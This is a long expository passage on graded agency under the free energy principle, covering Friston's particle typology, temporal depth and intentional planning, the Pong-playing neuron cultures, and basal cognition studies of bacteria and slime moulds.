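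The first division is between inert particles, which have no active states, and active particles, which have some. The inside of an inert particle can track the outside, and mathematically it behaves like a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. But nobody outside the particle could find this out, because the inside cannot affect the outside. The paper's example is the interior of a black hole. Friston and colleagues argue that claims about inference can therefore concern only active particles, so their theory avoids panpsychism, the view that mind is present in all matter.

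This argument excludes a stone only if the stone is inert. Under van Es and Kirchhoff's partition, the stone is not inert, because its warm core heats the layers around it and, through them, the air. Whether a stone counts as inert depends on what one wants to explain. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, notes that positions, velocities and irradiation may be enough to describe a solar system, while the internal states of each planet matter only at a finer scale. Similarly, a stone can be inert in a description of its flight and active in a description of how it cools. This is an example of contextual agency, if being an active particle has anything to do with agency.

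### Conservative particles

The second division concerns noise, the random fluctuations that push a system off the path it would otherwise take. The larger the deviation, the less probable the path. For a single variable, a deviation of 1 adds 0.5 nats to the surprisal if the noise variance is 1, and 50 nats if it is 0.01. As the noise shrinks, all the probability concentrates around the path with no deviation, which physicists call the path of least action.

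A conservative particle is an active particle whose sensory, active and internal states all follow paths of least action, while its surroundings may still fluctuate at random. Larger particles come closer to this because random fluctuations average out. The average of a million independent parts fluctuates by only a thousandth as much as each part does. Friston had already assumed that random fluctuations weaken at larger scales, and the 2022 paper suggests that one could regard all macroscopic particles as conservative. A particle in which random fluctuations still matter is dissipative.

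A conservative particle has no noise of its own, so its sensory path completely determines its active and internal paths. Its active states follow a path that lowers variational free energy, and the particle therefore appears to act in order to make its predictions come true. Friston and colleagues compare this behaviour to a thermostat's. They also show that the surprisal of an active and internal path has the form of an expected free energy, using an argument like the one Da Costa and colleagues later developed. They conclude that conservative particles "look as if they have purposeful behaviour", in that they appear to seek preferred sensations and information about what causes their sensations.

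As in Da Costa and colleagues' version, "preferred" only means "probable", so a system can easily appear purposeful. A warm stone reliably cools to the temperature of the night air. If its core, middle and surface layers form a suitable partition, the theory describes the stone as bringing about the sensations it prefers. The ambiguity term again makes no difference, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that modellers keep it so that simulated agents seek out clear evidence.

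### Strange particles

The final division depends on how a particle's own actions affect its internal states. In an ordinary particle, active states can influence internal states directly. In a strange particle they cannot, so the function describing how internal states change goes from fμ(s, a, μ) to fμ(s, μ). The particle's actions then affect its internal states only by changing its sensory states, either directly or through the surroundings. This makes its actions hidden causes of what it senses, along with external states. Friston and colleagues say that such a particle looks as if it infers its own actions if its internal paths correspond to a probability distribution over both external and active paths.

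A fish illustrates this. To an observer, the fish seems to search for food. From the fish's point of view, on this account, the water carries it towards food because that is how the world works. The fish's expectations then produce the movements that fulfil them. The fish could still learn that it controls its movements, but that would take more than being strange.

In a simulation of handwriting that works this way, the agent's model includes a sequence of points that attract its finger, represented as a process in the outside world. The model predicts what the agent should feel in its joints if the finger is moving towards the next point, and the active states apply the forces that make those predictions true. The finger traces what looks like a line of joined letters. When the agent receives only visual input, as if watching someone else write, one of its internal states responds to the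 same downward strokes as before, after a slight delay. Friston and colleagues compare this to mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another act.

The table shows the four kinds. Only some of the placements come from the 2022 paper, and the rest apply its definitions to other cases.

| Kind of particle | Condition | What one may say about it | Examples in the 2022 paper | Placements inferred from the definitions |
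|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | No active states | Its inside tracks the outside | The interior of a black hole | A stone, if its interior has no effect on its surroundings |
| Active | Has active states, which internal states can influence | Its behaviour can give evidence of the tracking | All the examples in the two rows below | A stone whose core warms the air |
| Conservative | Active, with negligible noise in its own states | It seems to act for a purpose | A thermostat | The same stone; a pendulum, but only loosely |
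| Strange | Conservative, with active states that reach internal ones only through sensory states | It seems to infer its own actions | A fish; human beings | A thermostat with no direct feedback from the heater |

The pendulum, the standard example of mere active inference in 2018, has no clear place in the 2022 typology. If the beam is the blanket, both pendulums push it, but the equations don't allow a blanket state that both the inside and the outside influence directly. Kirchhoff and colleagues associate active states with position and sensory states with velocity. If these are the position and velocity of the pendulum itself, a simple pendulum has no other states that could be internal, so it is not a particle.

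A stone can be conservative but, with this partition, it is not strange, because its active layer touches the core directly. The thermostat is more surprising. Suppose that s is a thermometer reading, μ a voltage in the controller, a the output of the heater and T the temperature of the room, and that, in suitable units,

ds/dt = T − s, dμ/dt = s − μ, da/dt = 20 − μ − a.

The heater's output affects the voltage only by warming the room and so changing the reading, and it does not appear in the equation for the voltage. Because s equals μ plus the rate of change of μ, the history of the voltage also determines the history of the reading, and therefore a distribution over what the room and the heater have been doing. If noise in the device is negligible, this thermostat meets the definition of a strange particle.

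In the theory's vocabulary, the thermostat would then look as if it infers its own actions, but few people would conclude that it has more agency than other thermostats. An engineer could add a wire from the heater to the controller, so that the controller could allow for heat already on its way into the room. The thermostat would then control the temperature better but would no longer be strange.

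### Can a system plan without knowing what it has done?

A strange particle has no direct access to its own actions, which seems a handicap for anything that needs to plan. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) gives some idea of how serious the handicap is by comparing planning agents that know their past actions with agents that have to infer them, though it does not simulate the equations for particles. Action-aware agents keep a record of every action and compare policies only by their future consequences. For action-unaware agents, as in the 2017 model, a policy is a hypothesis about past actions as well as a plan for future ones.

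Ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents learned to reach a goal in a T-shaped maze. Each had 100 episodes of four steps and up to 64 policies to consider. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what each move did. All the action-aware agents failed in the first six episodes, and from episode 33 all of them succeeded except in a handful of episodes. The action-unaware agents reached a 100% success rate from episode 36, though they made a few more mistakes overall.

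The second task was to cross a three-by-three grid, with up to 256 policies, six of which were optimal. All the action-aware agents succeeded for the first time in episode 37, and all the action-unaware agents in episode 38. Performance was less stable after that, with fewer than half of the agents reaching the goal in some episodes and deeper drops among the action-unaware agents. From about episode 60, both groups' success rates were mostly above 60%.

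The action-unaware agents kept track of their own behaviour using the same kind of evidence they had about the maze, as the free energy of each policy shows. The best policy usually had the lowest free energy by the end of an episode, because the agents had followed it and their observations fitted it. When an agent had done something else, that policy's free energy rose sharply.

This method requires much more computation. An action-aware agent that has passed through four states updates one set of four beliefs, while an action-unaware agent updates a set for each of the 64 policies, or 256 beliefs in all. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* acknowledges that the extra computation currently prevents the method from scaling to larger problems.

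Both tasks also favoured the action-unaware agents, because they could see their positions and each move always had the same effect. Once an agent has learned the effects of its moves, it can usually infer its last move from its previous and current positions. If two moves would have led to the same place, it does not matter which one it made. Inferring past actions would be harder if the agent could not see its position clearly or if its moves had unpredictable effects, since a change of position might then have several explanations. The results show that a planner can manage without a record of its actions in a small, predictable world, but they do not show how well it would do elsewhere.

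Together with the thermostat, the comparison also suggests that being strange is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency in the ordinary sense. An action-aware agent stores a copy of each action it executes, so its active states directly influence its internal states, and it does not meet the definition of a strange particle. Yet it plans at least as well as the action-unaware agent, with less computation. Friston and colleagues make the weaker claim that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

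Whether an animal counts as a strange particle depends on which of its states count as active. An efference copy is an internal copy of a motor command, which the brain can use to predict the effects of a movement. Friston and colleagues liken efference copies to a strange particle's beliefs about its actions, whereas *Active inference for action-unaware agents* treats action-unaware agents as lacking them. If the active states are the muscles, the animal can still be strange, because a copy that passes between two brain areas is an exchange among internal states. The animal cannot be strange if its active states include the motor neurons that send the copy.

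### Where could degrees enter?

The typology classifies particles by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a particle has active states and whether those states directly influence its interior. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, add another such condition. A metacognitive particle has beliefs about some of its own beliefs, while a merely cognitive one has beliefs only about the world. These conditions do not measure how much agency a system of a given kind has.

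A conservative particle is an idealisation, since no real system is entirely free of fluctuations. How closely a system approaches this ideal is a matter of degree, but it has little to do with agency. Ranking systems this way would place a stone above a swimming bacterium, because collisions with water molecules knock the bacterium off course within seconds and have no visible effect on the stone.

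Coupling between states also varies in strength. If a particle's active states had only a slight direct influence on its internal states, it would be almost strange. But as the improved thermostat illustrates, a weaker direct influence can mean worse control. The influence of internal states on the outside is a more promising quantity, because an agent should affect its surroundings. It is not enough by itself, since a large hot stone heats the air more than a small animal does.

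*Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) proposes a measure of the strength of the sense of agency in particles that have beliefs about their own internal states and actions. The measure is the mutual information between lower-level internal paths and active paths, according to the particle's own beliefs. It is zero if the particle believes that the two are independent, and it grows as the particle believes them to be more closely related. Like the inferred precision of the 2013 model, this sense of agency may not match the system's actual control.

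Friston and colleagues describe sentience as weak or strong. They use the word in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that rests on inference. A thermostat has weak sentience because it can represent and affect its surroundings in only one way. They add that the thermostat appears this way to a particle with a richer model, such as a person, so the ranking depends partly on the observer. Yet they suggest that experiments could show where molecules, mice and people belong in the hierarchy. Researchers would record a system and its surroundings over time, fit models with different couplings and noise, and compare how well they explain the data. Such a study could establish which states influence which, but researchers would still need a rule for turning the couplings into a rank.

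Temporal depth, the most natural candidate in the planning models, also gives a more plausible order here, and Kirchhoff and colleagues favour it too. Friston and colleagues are deliberately vague about how far ahead a conservative particle looks. Some, they say, have short horizons and respond almost by reflex, as in chemotaxis, the movement of cells along chemical gradients. Others have long horizons and may show curiosity. Strange particles are a subclass of conservative ones, so their definition does not require them to look far ahead, and the thermostat is one that does not.

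The planning horizon is a property of the generative model and does not follow from the pattern of influences between states. Two particles with identical connections could plan different distances ahead, or one could plan while the other does not. Friston and colleagues' later division of behaviour into reactive, sentient and intentional kinds therefore depends on what a system anticipates and what it plans towards.

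## How do reacting, planning and pursuing a goal differ?

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, proposed that temporal depth, or how far ahead a system's model reaches, separates agents from everything else the theory covers. The theory describes a virus as making inferences about its surroundings, and natural selection as inference about which organisms suit an environment. Friston looked for a relevant difference between a virus and a vegan because he did not want to conclude that viruses or natural selection have minds.

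Friston argues that because an action's consequences come after it, a system can infer them only if it has a model of the future. He calls systems with such models agents. On his account, a virus responds to present conditions, while a vegan can simulate several courses of action and choose the one with the least surprising outcome. Natural selection also discards worse options, but through the deaths of organisms, whereas a planner can reject an action without trying it.

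Friston also argues that systems with deep models must choose the actions that minimise expected surprise, since systems that did otherwise could not exist. This claim is too strong, because an animal can survive many bad choices and, as Millidge and colleagues showed, keeping free energy low now does not entail minimising expected free energy. The definition of an agent doesn't need this argument, because a system that compares futures meets the definition even if it chooses badly.

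In the paper, Friston also proposes temporal depth as the basis of consciousness. This is a much larger claim, and he gives little reason to think that comparing possible futures requires experience. He also thinks that depth varies between waking and sleep, and that a person who loses consciousness has only reflexes left. If so, a ranking of agency by depth would have to apply to a system at a particular time.

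Friston suggests that the time a system takes to return to the same state is an outward sign of how far ahead it plans. For example, he drinks a latte in the park every morning and attends midnight mass every Christmas, while a virus is unlikely to last a year. This is a poor test, because Halley's comet returns about every 76 years but does not plan.

### Anticipation without alternatives

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (2020), apply a similar idea to cognition. Bacteria adjust their activity to changes around them, and some accounts therefore credit them with cognition. Corcoran and colleagues think flexible adaptation is not enough, and that a cogniser must be able to detach itself from the present and consider what would happen if it acted differently. According to *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, a review of the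 debate, their criterion requires representations decoupled from current input and a deep hierarchical model of the environment.

Allostasis is an intermediate case, in which an organism regulates its body by anticipating what it will need. The human body begins to release insulin at the taste of food, before the sugar reaches the blood. This response anticipates a change, but it does not involve comparing eating with not eating. Critics of Corcoran and colleagues hold that allostatic control is enough for cognition. However "cognition" is defined, the insulin example shows that a system can anticipate changes without having predictions about actions it will not take. "Temporal depth" can therefore refer either to how far ahead a system's predictions reach or to whether they also cover such actions.

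Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, accept that goal-directedness is widespread, but they use temporal depth to tell its kinds apart. They start from the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between purposeful behaviour, such as lionesses splitting up to cut off their prey's escape, and processes that merely have an end state. They also draw on Levin, who finds goals at every level from cells to societies.

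Their simplest case is a cup of tea that cools to room temperature. One can call this temperature the tea's goal, but the rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature between the tea and the room. Natural selection also lacks foresight, in their view, although it operates on a far larger scale. A woman who adds cold milk to her tea, by contrast, expects that the tea would scald her without it, and if she is unsure, she can take a small sip to find out. Her choice depends on what she thinks would happen under each alternative.

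Mayr explained purpose through programs, so he considered a migrating bird's behavior purposeful because its genes have programmed it to migrate. Beni and Friston's criterion for advanced agency requires more than a program, even one that works perfectly. If shorter days simply trigger the flight, the bird resembles the tea more than the tea drinker.

Beni and Friston promise a measure of goal-directedness, but they use temporal depth mainly as a threshold between things that have none, such as the tea, and things that have some, such as the tea drinker. They do not explain how to find the depth of a real animal's model, or whether an animal that plans a week ahead has more agency than one that plans a day ahead. They also equate planners with strange particles, although a thermostat can meet that definition without looking ahead.

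### Three rules for choosing an action

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of behaviour by how a system chooses its actions. A reactive system responds to the present state without anticipating the consequences, as a reflex or a thermostat does. A standard example from machine learning is an agent with a look-up table that lists the value of each action in each state. The agent takes the action with the highest value for its current state. It may have learned those values from long experience, but it doesn't consider the future when it chooses.

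In sentient behaviour, the agent predicts what it would sense after each action u and scores the action by its expected free energy, G(u). It then chooses among actions the way the agent in the 2017 model chooses among policies, with a precision of 1.

Intentional behaviour adds a second term, H(u), which penalises actions that take the agent off the path to an intended state:

P(u) = exp(−G(u) − H(u)) / Σ exp(−G(u′) − H(u′)).

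The preferences in G concern outcomes, which the agent can observe, while the intended state behind H is a hidden state of the world. For example, a broken fuel gauge that reads "full" could satisfy a driver who wants that reading, but not one who wants a full tank.

Friston and colleagues say that thermostats are merely reactive, that insects might be sentient but not intentional, and that mammals might be intentional. A baby could not act intentionally by their definition, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states, and they say the same of an "unexplainable neural network". They offer these examples as illustrations and did not test them on animals. The categories cannot be fixed properties of species, since babies are mammals, or of individuals, since an adult who plans a journey still pulls her hand from a hot stove by reflex.

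The border between reactive and sentient behaviour is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Friston and colleagues class KL control as reactive, even though an agent using it looks ahead. It knows its present state and minimises the divergence between the states it anticipates and the states it prefers. The simulated agent of 2013, which decided over 16 rounds whether to wait for a better offer, could see every state and used a divergence of this kind. It would therefore count as merely reactive, although it planned to the end of the game. By this classification, uncertainty about hidden states, rather than foresight, distinguishes sentient behaviour.

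### Working backwards from the goal

The agent calculates H by working backwards from the intended state. Suppose an animal in a hall intends to be in the garden. One door leads to a storeroom with no other exit. The other leads to a corridor, then the kitchen, then the garden. The animal marks the kitchen as one move from the garden, the corridor as two and the hall as three, and stops there because it has reached its own position. Its next move must take it to a place within two moves of the garden, so it should not enter the storeroom.

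The storeroom might still offer more to learn. If its expected free energy were 1 nat, compared with 1.5 for the corridor, the animal would choose it with a probability of 0.62 without an intended state. A penalty of 6.9 nats, the negative logarithm of 0.001, lowers that probability to 0.002. If two doors led towards the garden, the animal would choose between them based on expected free energy.

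Friston and colleagues call this method inductive planning. It is fast because it needs only yes-or-no information about which states lead to which. It also requires the agent to know those connections, its own position and its goal precisely.

One test used a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves balls between towers to reach a target arrangement. This version had four balls, three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents that had already learned the rules attempted the same 100 problems, with 12 moves allowed per problem. Both evaluated only their next move. The agent without an intended state preferred arrangements that looked like the target, and it failed whenever a problem required five or more moves. The agent with an intended state solved all 100 problems, including some that required eight or more moves.

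The agents differed in how they searched as well as in what kind of goal they had. The first agent considered only how closely an arrangement resembled the target, so it could get stuck when it had to move away from the target before approaching it. The second could work out distances up to 64 moves back from the target. An agent without an intended state could also solve these problems by searching further ahead, but this would take a great deal of computation. If each move offers five options, there are 390,625 sequences of eight moves, many of which lead to the same arrangements. The result is good evidence that working backwards is efficient, but weaker evidence that having an intention, rather than a better search method, made the difference.

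In a second test, an agent explored a maze of 100 squares, sensing only whether its current square was white or black. Over 256 steps it visited every square, returning to familiar ones only after it had seen the rest. Friston and colleagues then gave it an intended location and a preference for white squares. When the preference was mild, with odds of about 2.7 to 1, the agent took a short cut across a black square. When the odds were about 55 to 1, it took a route of about 20 steps that stayed on white. The agent thus headed for its intended state, but only by routes its preferences allowed.

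Agents that calculate backward from a goal make it harder to treat temporal depth, or how far ahead an agent looks, as a scale of agency. They evaluate policies only one step ahead, but their goals can be dozens of moves away, so their depth depends on whether the backward calculation counts. Other agents can plan long sequences of actions for the sensations they expect to result, without having an intended state. Intentional behaviour is therefore a different way of using a model, and it need not involve looking further ahead.

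The definition also doesn't restrict where the goal comes from. The modellers supplied the intended states in the maze and the puzzle, for example. A cleaning robot that estimated its position, scored its moves by expected free energy and worked backwards from its charging dock would count as intentional. It would therefore rank above an insect or a baby, even though its manufacturer had chosen the goal. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject this ranking because they require an agent's norms to arise from its own organisation.

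### Neurons that play Pong

The three definitions respond to a dispute about living cells. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultured neurons to a simplified version of Pong, an arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. They grew the neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells and usually placed about a million on a chip covered with electrodes.

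Eight electrodes stimulated a sensory area, and the place and frequency of the pulses indicated the ball's position. A computer read the activity of two motor regions, one of which moved the paddle up and the other down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst at 100 pulses per second. After a miss, the culture received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. This design came from the theory. If neurons act to keep their input predictable, they should learn to avoid misses without the experimenters needing to know what neurons find rewarding.

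The main comparison covered 399 sessions, of which 101 used mouse cultures and 138 used human ones. There were three controls. In 80 sessions the chip held only growth medium, in 42 the cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and in 38 random noise in a computer simulation moved the paddle. Only the mouse and human cultures playing the game had significantly longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five, and by then they outperformed all three controls.

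The advantage was less consistent on other measures. For example, mouse cultures did not miss the first ball significantly less often than chips without cells. Part of the human cultures' improvement was also a recovery from a bad start. In the first five minutes, they did worse than the mouse cultures, the chips without cells and the computer simulation.

A second experiment of 486 sessions compared types of feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals, some received silence after a miss before the ball restarted, and some received no feedback, with the game continuing after a miss. Only the first group improved significantly over time. Later in the session, the silence group did better than the no-feedback group. Kagan and colleagues suggest that silence still made a miss less predictable than a hit, because the restart was random.

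The results fit the prediction that neurons avoid unpredictable input, but they also fit simpler mechanisms. Kagan and colleagues note that the predictable burst may stabilise the connections between neurons, since high firing rates are known to strengthen them, while the noise after a miss may destabilise them. They regard this as a possible mechanism behind the theory's account. It would also let a culture improve without comparing possible futures.

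The researchers used the entropy of the cultures' activity as a stand-in for average surprise. As predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation. But it rose even higher after silence, from which the cultures learned less, so surprise measured this way doesn't explain how much they learned. The cultures also did not reliably retain what they learned between sessions. Kagan and colleagues describe their evidence for the theory as supportive but "not conclusive".

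### Were the cultures sentient?

Kagan and colleagues used "sentience" to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Fuat Balci and colleagues published an objection to this description in *Neuron* in 2023. Friston and colleagues, including Kagan, responded with their technical definition of sentient behaviour as planning based on sensory consequences. They leave open whether the same mathematics could account for subjective experience.

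This response clarifies that the claim is not about feelings, but it also changes what the experiment has to show. A culture could meet the 2022 definition by adjusting its connections in response to stimulation, but to meet the 2023 definition it has to choose actions based on their predicted consequences. Better play is good evidence that the culture adapts, but much weaker evidence that it plans.

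Friston and colleagues support the stronger claim with a simulation. On a board of five by six squares, a ball moves diagonally one square at a time above a paddle one square wide. The agent receives 30 inputs, one for each square, and all of them become random when it misses the ball. At first it doesn't know which inputs go with which hidden states, but it learns that some states, the misses, produce unpredictable inputs. This ambiguity gives them a high expected free energy, so the agent avoids them. In a run of 512 steps, representing about two minutes, the agent missed every ball until about step 150 and then had rallies of up to seven hits.

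On a board eight squares wide and four high, the ball has more room to move sideways and returns sooner. Learning took about twice as long, and rallies lasted only one to four hits. Friston and colleagues then made hitting the ball the agent's intended state. After about a minute of simulated time, the agent had rallies of four to six hits, and after about three minutes it played fluently. The living cultures never played like this, so Friston and colleagues suggest that their behaviour might be called sentient but not intentional.

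One difficulty with this inference is that the modellers did not fit the simulation to recordings from the cultures. They compared a general pattern, the appearance of short rallies after a minute or so, which many mechanisms could produce. They also gave the simulated agent, but not the cultures, a model with 40 hidden states in a fixed, repeating order. If the ball turns back as soon as it reaches an edge, its motion repeats every 8 steps across the five columns and every 10 across the six rows, so the whole pattern repeats every 40 steps. The agent had to learn what each state looked like, but starting with a cycle of the right length helped it a good deal.

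A reactive player could also do better than the simulated planner. It could use a look-up table with an entry for every combination of paddle position, ball position and ball direction. Once the paddle is under the ball, the player can use the table to move it sideways with the ball at every step, and will never miss. Friston and colleagues mention that one could model the game by keeping the paddle under the ball, and say that their agent does not behave this way. But if a reactive player can have endless rallies and a planner only short ones, we cannot tell whether a culture plans from the length of its rallies.

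Short rallies do not show that a culture lacks an intended state either. The simulated agent with intentions had rallies of only four to six after a minute on the wider board, while the one without them reached seven on the easier board. A culture with an intended state could also play badly because of handicaps the simulated agents did not have, such as poor input or too few active cells in one motor region. In the pilot studies, cultures played better when they received more detailed information about the ball, and those with very uneven activity in the two motor regions did no better than controls.

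The paddle's movements might be more informative than the score. In a video caption, Kagan and colleagues point out that after a hit, and before the ball has reached the back wall, the paddle often moves to where the ball will return. If this happened more often than expected by chance across many sessions, it would be evidence of anticipation, although a learned table could also produce the same movements.

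*Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* (2025), the journal version of the simulation paper, describes the experiment more cautiously than the preprint. Its abstract replaces the preprint's claim that cultures "spontaneously learn to play Pong" with the claim that they "modulated activity to improve gameplay". The journal version keeps the division into reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour.

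### Can reinforcement learning explain such behaviour?

Friston and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. They argue that experimenters cannot reward a culture because nobody knows what would reward it, whereas the free energy principle implies that it will avoid surprise. The principle does have an advantage here, because it suggested in advance which signal should follow a miss. But a reinforcement learning theorist can now propose that predictable input is rewarding to neurons, and an agent that maximised this reward would also learn to avoid misses.

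The claim is more plausible for model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns which action to take in each state without predicting the results. Such an agent is reactive by definition, though it may play Pong very well. But Friston and colleagues themselves describe model-based reinforcement learning as selecting actions after simulating possible futures, which is what they require of sentient behaviour.

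It can also reproduce the planning they call intentional. Suppose the animal in the hall loses one point for every move until it reaches the garden. The best total it can expect is −1 from the kitchen, −2 from the corridor, −3 from the hall and −4 from the storeroom. An agent that maximises its total score will therefore move from the hall to the corridor, as it would under inductive planning. Friston and colleagues trace their method to dynamic programming, which is also a standard way of calculating such scores in reinforcement learning. They say their agent optimises no reward or cost, but their calculation assigns a high cost to states off the path to the goal.

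The two approaches may still differ in how agents explore and how quickly they learn. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the Pong-playing cultures with deep reinforcement learning, which uses artificial neural networks, on sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. A difference in efficiency could count against particular algorithms, but it would not show whether the cultures predict the consequences of their actions.

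Psychologists have a more direct test for animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant away from the lever, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses because it expects the food, it should press less as soon as it returns, before it can learn that pressing now leads to something bad. If it presses out of habit, it will continue for a while. An equivalent test for the cultures would change the value of a signal outside the game, then check whether play changed at once. Neither the 2022 experiment nor the simulations included such a test.

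## What does research on cells and simple organisms show about degrees of agency?

It is still unclear whether the neurons that played Pong anticipated anything. Most organisms have no neurons, yet they find food, avoid harm and change their behaviour after experience. Basal cognition is the study of these abilities in cells, tissues and organisms without brains. It supplies graded accounts of agency with much of their evidence about systems between thermostats and animals that plan.

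### A toolkit or a continuum?

The field took its name from a 2018 workshop in Austria. In 2021 Pamela Lyon, Fred Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin edited two issues of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* on it, the first mainly about single cells and the second about many-celled organisms and nervous systems. Their introduction, *Reframing cognition* (2021), divides cognition into a toolkit of capacities that researchers can study relatively independently, including sensing, memory, valence (treating things as good or bad), learning, decision-making and communication.

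Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, give nearly the same list and call basal cognition "a method, not a kind of cognition". Researchers look for the simplest organism that has a capacity, work out how the capacity works there, and then check whether the same principles hold in more complex organisms. This approach allows for discontinuities as well as continuities. It also suggests a profile of capacities more than a single scale, since an organism could have a good memory but hardly communicate.

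Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2023), in *From reinforcement learning to agency*, go further and argue for a continuum from physics to mind, on the grounds that evolution is gradual and that every person developed gradually from a single cell. But a gradual process can still cross a threshold, as when water cools smoothly and freezes at a particular temperature. If nobody can name the day on which an embryo becomes an agent, the boundary may be blurred, but it does not follow that the egg was already an agent to a small degree.

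The surveys also define cognition broadly. Lyon and Cheng accept a definition that covers all acquiring, storing and using of information from the environment, and conclude that all life is cognitive. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, note that the toolkit was built from capacities researchers had already observed in bacteria. Finding these capacities in bacteria is therefore unsurprising, and the interesting question is what they amount to in particular cases.

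### Bacteria that compare and anticipate

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown used a tracking microscope to follow single *E. coli* cells through a liquid. A cell swam fairly straight for 0.86 seconds on average, tumbled for 0.14 seconds, and set off in a new and largely random direction. Its runs became longer when it was swimming towards more of an attractant, but stayed about the usual length when it was swimming away. Later experiments showed that the cell in effect compares the last second with the three seconds before it. Lyon and Cheng count this as short-term memory that guides action.

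The simplest explanation is a chemical feedback loop. When an attractant binds to the cell's receptors, it quickly weakens the signal that causes tumbling. Enzymes then slowly modify the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level, and the lag between the two reactions acts as the cell's memory. Nothing in this mechanism represents where the food is or compares one direction with another. Julius Adler found in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards chemicals that resemble its nutrients but it cannot digest, as one would expect if the receptors alone determine its response.

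Seifert and colleagues call the same behaviour reinforcement learning. They cite work by Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola, who started from the fact that bacteria soon eat away any gradient they swim up. Celani and Vergassola found that the cells' response to past concentrations is a good way to collect as much attractant as possible in the worst-case environment. But natural selection can produce an optimal response without any bacterium learning it.

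To make learning in single cells more plausible, Seifert and colleagues simulated a gene whose rate of transcription followed the brightness of one pixel in a video. The number of RNA copies in the simulated cell correlated with the pixel's brightness a little later, and they conclude that even the simplest organisms might be reinforcement learners. The correlation requires only that the brightness changes slowly and that the copies last for a while. The water level in a leaky bucket correlates with the next minute's rain for the same reason. To be a reinforcement learner, a cell would also have to use this information to get more reward.

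Real *E. coli* provide better evidence of anticipation. When a mammal swallows the bacterium, its surroundings first become warmer and then lose their oxygen. Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported in 2008 that when they warmed cultures from 25 to 37°C, the cells turned down genes for using oxygen, although oxygen was still available. They then grew bacteria in conditions where warming came before a rise in oxygen instead. Within a few hundred generations, warming had less effect on these genes.

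An inherited connection between a temperature signal and some genes is enough to explain this response. Cells with a useful connection left more descendants, and when the connection became harmful, cells with a weaker one left more. No single cell learned that warmth precedes a lack of oxygen. In this respect the response resembles the release of insulin at the taste of food.

In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) draw a different lesson from the weakened link. They argue that because the link can evolve, it belongs to the bacterium's own organisation and does not simply follow from physical law. This separates the bacterium from a cooling cup of tea, but a thermostat's wiring can also change. The remaining difference is that someone has to redesign the thermostat, while the bacterium changed without a designer. That difference matters to Barandiaran and colleagues, who require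 an agent's norms to come from its own organisation, but the bacterium still ranks near the bottom for those who measure agency by planning.

### Slime moulds and the traces of experience

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can grow large enough to see. In a 2008 experiment, Tetsu Saigusa, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let slime moulds creep along narrow lanes in warm, damp air. The researchers made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes three times, at intervals of an hour, and the slime moulds slowed down each time. They then left the air warm and damp, but many of the slime moulds still slowed down at about the time a fourth cold spell would have come. After this rhythm faded, a single cold spell hours later could bring it back.

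The researchers' own model explains this without assuming that the cell expects anything about the weather. The cell's contents oscillate at many different rates, and hourly shocks synchronize the oscillations with a period of about an hour. An hour after the last shock, a 60-minute oscillation is back where it was when the shock came, while a 40-minute one has completed a cycle and a half and is at the opposite point. The hourly oscillations therefore act together and slow the cell. The effect disappears as they fall out of sync, and one new shock can synchronize them again.

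On this explanation, the slime mould can still fairly be said to anticipate the event, because it does beforehand what it would normally do in response. But it does not consider alternative actions. A stronger test would offer it a shelter that it could reach in time only by setting off early. If it still slowed down on schedule, even though this left it exposed, the rhythm alone would explain its behaviour.

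Habituation, a declining response to something that repeatedly proves harmless, is one of the simplest forms of learning. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims cite studies of habituation in the single-celled organism *Stentor* and in slime moulds as evidence that learning does not require neurons. Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour published the best-known slime mould experiment in 2016. The cells had to cross a bridge of jelly to reach food, and some bridges contained harmless amounts of quinine or caffeine. At first the slime moulds crossed the bitter bridges reluctantly, but by the sixth day they were as fast as slime moulds on plain bridges. After two days without the bitter substance, they were reluctant again.

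Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa, so fatigue cannot explain why they stopped hesitating. Aurèle Boussard, Dussutour and colleagues later found evidence of a simple mechanism. They trained slime moulds with salt for six days, let them dry into a dormant state for a month, and found them still habituated when revived. The slime moulds had absorbed salt during the training and kept it. Making untrained ones absorb salt for two hours had the same effect as the training, so the stored salt may be the memory. Something in the cell could also explain why, in another experiment, an untrained slime mould became habituated after being fused with a trained one for three hours.

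This could still be learning even though its mechanism has been found, since animal memories have physical traces too. But the mechanism suggests that the ability is narrow. Absorbed salt can make a slime mould less sensitive to salt, but it cannot record that salt usually leads to food in one place and danger in another. If learning contributes to a system's degree of agency, what the system can learn seems to matter at least as much as whether it learns.

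### Worms that grow two heads

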